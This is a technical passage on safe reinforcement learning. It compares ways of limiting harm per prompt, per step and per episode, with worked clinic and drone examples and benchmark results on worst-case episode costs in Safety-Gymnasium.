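
Suppose the model has two candidate replies to a dangerous prompt, a refusal with a reward of 0 and a cost of −4, and a harmful answer with a reward of 6 and a cost of 5. LARA chooses the harmful answer if 6 − 5λ is greater than 4λ, which happens when λ is below about 0.67. Adding harmless prompts to the calibration set lowers the average cost at any given λ, so a smaller λ is enough to meet the limit. Enough harmless prompts could bring λ below 0.67 and switch the reply from the refusal to the harmful answer, even though the dangerous prompt hasn't changed.

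### Limits for a single prompt

Applying the policy-level constraint to each prompt separately would prevent low costs on one prompt from offsetting high costs on another. The table shows how this and the other requirements apply to the model whose replies cost −10 on half of the prompts and 5 on the rest.

| Requirement | Does the model pass? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts and replies (Safe-RLHF) | Yes, with an average of −2.5 | The average over the chosen mix of prompts |
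| The same average at 95% confidence (HC-RLHF) | Yes, typically with 30 test prompts | The same average |
| Total improvement of at least κ (RAD) | Yes, if the reference costs are −5 and 5 and κ is at most 2.5 | Neither a single prompt nor the worst replies |
| Average over the replies to each prompt (the form used by OPLB) | No | Each prompt, on average over its replies |
| No unsafe reply to any prompt (the aim of RePO) | No | Every reply |

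The fourth requirement still lets safe replies to a prompt offset harmful replies to the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time, at a cost of −10, and otherwise gives a harmful answer, at a cost of 10. The average cost is −2, so the model meets the requirement. A user who sends the request five times, in separate conversations, has a 92% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

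The last requirement closes this gap, but testing can't confirm that a model meets it, because there are too many possible prompts and replies. Developers can still measure the share of replies whose cost exceeds the threshold, as well as the average cost. That share would have shown that half of the replies from the model in the table were unsafe. Developers should also report it separately for different kinds of request, because an overall rate of 2% could mean that 40% of replies are unsafe for one prompt in twenty and none are unsafe for the rest.

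## What does a limit per action miss when harm builds up?

A limit on each action does not limit the total harm, because the number of actions can grow. If each of T actions has an expected cost of at most τ, their total expected cost can be as high as Tτ. A clinic that treats twice as many patients may therefore cause twice as much harm under the same guarantee. Actions can also change the situation the learner faces next, so a series of actions that each meet the limit can lead to a situation where every option is harmful.

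### A small risk repeated 10,000 times

Suppose the cost is 1 for a serious harm and 0 otherwise, the limit on expected cost is 0.001, and each action independently causes harm with probability 0.001. After 10,000 actions, the expected number of harms is 10. The probability that none of the actions causes harm is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The expected number of harms would still be 10 if they had a common cause. For example, there might be a 0.1% chance that a hidden flaw makes all 10,000 actions harmful, and a 99.9% chance that none of them are.

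To choose a limit for single actions, the designer can start from the whole run. Let ρ be the highest acceptable probability of any harm in T actions. If harms are independent and each action causes one with probability q, the requirement is

1 − (1 − q)^T ≤ ρ, so q ≤ 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/T).

For small ρ, this is almost exactly ρ/T. A limit of ρ/T also works when harms are not independent, because the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With ρ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the limit is one in a million, a thousand times stricter than before. If the learner has to estimate the risks, its confidence sets can also fail with probability δ, so the overall bound is ρ + δ.

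### What the stricter limit costs

Suppose a full dose of a drug causes the harm with probability 0.01, and both risk and benefit are proportional to the dose. Under a limit of 0.001, each of the 10,000 patients can have a tenth of a dose, and the total benefit equals that of 1,000 full doses. Under a limit of one in a million, each patient can have a ten-thousandth of a dose. The total benefit is then T × (ρ/T)/0.01 = 1, the same as giving one patient a full dose. The number of patients, T, cancels out, so treating more patients doesn't increase the total benefit.

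Small doses do better if the risk falls faster than the benefit as the dose shrinks. With a risk of 0.01x² at dose x, the stricter limit permits a hundredth of a dose, and the total benefit is 100. An operation with a fixed risk of 0.001 cannot be scaled down, and the clinic can perform only ten. A budget for the total risk, as in bandits with knapsacks, would let the clinic divide the risk unevenly without changing the total.

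The clinic also can't confirm from the run alone that an action meets such a strict limit. Even if 10,000 uses of an action cause no harm, the 95% upper bound on its risk is about 0.0003, which is 300 times the limit. The clinic would need about three million uses without harm to bring that bound down to the limit. The regret bound for LC-LUCB also becomes useless. Its factor (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) is at least 500,000 if the safe action earns no more than half of the highest possible reward. Multiplying that factor by √T gives far more than 10,000, the most a learner could lose. So the designer has to justify a limit this strict mainly with knowledge from outside the run.

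### A treatment that leaves no safe choice

Bandit problems assume that an action changes the learner's information but not later contexts. This assumption fails when a clinic treats the same patient week after week with a drug that the body adapts to. Suppose each week of treatment has a benefit of 1, a pause has none, and the weekly limit on expected cost is 0.3. After a pause, the count in the first column returns to zero.

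| Weeks of treatment in a row so far | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 or more | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A learner that knows every number in this table but checks only the current week's cost will treat the patient for three weeks, at costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the fourth week, both options exceed the limit. Better estimates would not prevent this, because the learner's estimates were already correct. A contextual bandit algorithm could use the number of weeks as the context, but its model leaves out how this week's choice affects next week's context. A learner that considered the costs of later weeks would pause after every second week of treatment. It would never exceed the limit and would still obtain two thirds of the benefit of continuous treatment.

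*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. This can be true even when the next action is within the limit. If a pause after two weeks cost 0.35 instead of 0.2, the learner could still treat the patient that week at a cost of 0.3, but a violation would follow a week later. To prevent that, the learner would have to pause after one week. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term viability kernel for the set of states from which a learner can avoid failure forever.

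Whether a state is safe in this sense can also depend on what the learner does next. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore defines a feasible set for each policy, which is the set of states from which that policy never violates the constraint. In the original table, a patient who has had two weeks of treatment is in the feasible set of a policy that pauses next, but not in the feasible set of a policy that always treats.

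Once no safe action is left, the learner needs another goal. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) proposes minimizing the size of future violations, and describes a state by the worst violation that follows it. After three weeks of treatment, a pause exceeds the limit by 0.3 once, while continuing exceeds it by 0.1 every week. A learner that minimizes the worst violation would keep the patient on the drug indefinitely, while one that minimizes the total would favour a pause if treatment would otherwise continue for more than three further weeks.

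### Limits at every step

A Markov decision process includes the effect of actions on later situations. At step h, the learner observes a state s_h and chooses an action a_h. The next state follows a probability distribution that depends only on s_h and a_h. An episode has H steps, such as the weeks of one patient's treatment, and the learner goes through K episodes. A constrained Markov decision process also gives each step a cost, and the usual constraint limits the expected total for an episode:

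E[ c_1(s_1, a_1) + … + c_H(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ d.

With H = 1, this is a bandit problem.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, set a limit for each step instead:

c_h(s_h, a_h) ≤ τ at every step of every episode.

Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, builds a certified set of actions for each state, much as LC-LUCB does for each context. It then works backwards from the last step to estimate the future reward after each certified action, and chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate of total reward. With high probability, no action it takes in any episode has an expected cost above τ. The regret grows as the square root of the number of steps, times a factor that rises as the smallest safety gap in any state shrinks.

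The theorem assumes that the learner knows a safe action and its cost in every state. No action is safe for the patient who has had three weeks of treatment, so the theorem does not cover that patient. The assumption is reasonable where doing nothing always causes little harm, but pausing treatment can be harmful.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, point out that the 2021 assumption lets the learner handle the safety of each step separately. Their own algorithm, LSVI-NEW, allows for unsafe states. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it certifies an action only if

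- the pessimistic cost is within the limit for every next state that the action could lead to;
- every one of those next states is itself in the certified set for the following step.

In the clinic, the second condition rules out a third week of treatment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint then holds at every step of every episode.

LSVI-NEW must be given one complete plan, with known costs, that is safe from the first step to the last, though it does not need a known safe action in every state. It also needs a list of which next states are possible after each action, but not their probabilities. The learner can enter a harmful state that the list omits, and it may reject the best action forever if the list includes a harmful state that can never occur. Shi and colleagues conclude that without this information no safe algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than the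 number of steps.

Under the definition of safety used for LSVI-NEW, any nonzero probability of a violation makes an action unsafe. If a week of treatment had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing full adaptation, LSVI-NEW could never select treatment. When every useful action carries some small risk of an irreversible change, the designer has to accept a positive probability of violation and return to the ρ/T calculation.

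Shi and colleagues also prove that, given enough episodes, any safe algorithm has regret of at least H/(24Δ²) on some problem. Δ is the limit minus the cost of the known plan's most costly step, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary with the next state. For episodes of ten steps (H = 10), the bound is about 42 if Δ is 0.1 and about 4,200 if Δ is 0.01.

### A limit for each episode

A limit at every step can be too cautious when only the total matters. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a short time but must not empty its battery. The paper keeps the usual limit d on the expected total of an episode and requires the learner to satisfy it in every episode, so an episode below the limit cannot make up for one above it.

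The algorithm starts with a known policy whose expected total is below the limit by a margin ξ. Before each episode, it computes policies that trade reward against safety, with a weight λ on safety. It searches for a small λ for which even the pessimistic estimate of the total meets the limit. If the largest allowed λ doesn't achieve this, the algorithm uses the known safe policy for that episode. This happens only on the order of log K times over K episodes, up to factors that include 1/ξ². With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy satisfies the limit, and the regret grows as √K.

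The theorem covers a single constraint and assumes that every episode starts in the same state. It also assumes that the learner knows the reward and cost of each action in advance and must learn only how states change. Kitamura and colleagues say that extending the theorem to unknown rewards and costs is straightforward.

They describe a per-step limit as a special case of their constraint. If an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps and the limit is zero, meeting the limit means never taking an unsafe step. However, their algorithm cannot solve this version, because it needs a known policy whose cost is below the limit by a positive margin, and no policy can have fewer than zero unsafe steps.

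For a patient with four weeks of treatment, an episode limit of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 permits treatment in all four weeks, since the costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 1.0. The fourth week's cost exceeds the weekly limit of 0.3. If treatment then ends, stopping adds a cost of 0.6, which isn't counted because it falls after the end of the episode. To count it, the designer has to extend the episode or give the final state a cost. LSVI-NEW's constraint applies to the final state.

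| Method | What it limits | What the learner must know | What can still be high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues, 2021 | Expected cost of every action | A safe action in every state | The total for an episode |
| Shi and colleagues | Expected cost of every possible transition | A safe plan and all possible next states | The total for an episode |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Expected total cost of every episode | A safe policy for the whole episode | The cost of one step, and the total in unlucky episodes |

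The last entry matters for the drone because a limit of d on the expected cost of each episode doesn't cap the energy a single flight uses. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, nine flights in ten need 50, and the tenth needs 200. The average is 65, well within capacity, but one flight in ten runs out of power. The limit also doesn't cap the total over many episodes, since K episodes can have an expected total cost of Kd.

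### The worst episodes of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much the total cost varies between episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each step in violation adds to the cost. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25.

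They tested five standard algorithms that try to keep the expected total within the budget. Three of them penalize cost with a weight that rises and falls, like the Lagrangian method in the previous section. All five use neural networks, and the theorems above do not cover them. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes. The last column gives the average cost of the ten worst episodes, which is the CVaR over the worst 10%.

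| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
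| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so they show a failure to meet the ordinary constraint, not a weakness in the constraint itself. Only CPO (constrained policy optimization) fits the paper's title, because it stayed within budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned little reward.

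CPO's ten worst episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, and the other 90 average less than 6. If every step had the same independent 1.9% chance of adding 1 to the cost, the worst tenth would average only about 27. The costs therefore cluster in a few episodes. Some of this clustering may come from harder layouts, since each episode has a new one. The robot may also keep committing violations once it starts. Tetteh and Fleming plotted episodes for another algorithm, and the highest-cost ones accumulated violations over long stretches.

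### Where stricter constraints worked

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst episodes within the budget on PointGoal1. They tested four approaches:

- a learned estimate of which states allow the robot to remain safe;
- a record of the remaining budget as part of the state, with a penalty after overspending;
- a price on cost that responds to the worst recent episodes instead of the average;
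- a prediction of the whole cost distribution for each action.

None of the 17 policies that Tetteh and Fleming plotted, including one trained without a constraint, met the budget in its worst tenth of episodes. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Two of the approaches failed in the same way on PointButton1. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

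The results were much better on locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run and each step above a speed limit costs 1. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a worst-tenth cost of 597. OQ-SAC, which penalizes the predicted upper tail of the cost, reduced both to zero, with an average reward of 2,868 compared with 3,255 for SAC-Lagrangian. OQ-SAC met the tail criterion in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth, but did not meet it on any of four navigation tasks.

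A designer can sometimes control the worst episodes with a stricter limit on the mean cost, without treating the tail separately. On the two locomotion tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them, versions of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean cost also kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. SAC-Lagrangian did too when they trained it with a target for the average cost of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, instead of 25. These tests of lower targets used one training run each, and SAC-Lagrangian's reward on HalfCheetah was only 1,693.

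Tetteh and Fleming link success to how often an episode can be both safe and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes stayed within the budget, and the median reward was 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined safety with a high reward. The pattern fits all eight tasks, but every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so another difference between the two groups could explain it.

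Another test on PointGoal1 varied the number of hazards, with one training run for each setting. The average cost of OQ-SAC's worst tenth of episodes was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. With two hazards it was 116, higher than with four, even though 94 of 100 episodes stayed within the budget. The robot's average reward in that setting was slightly below zero.
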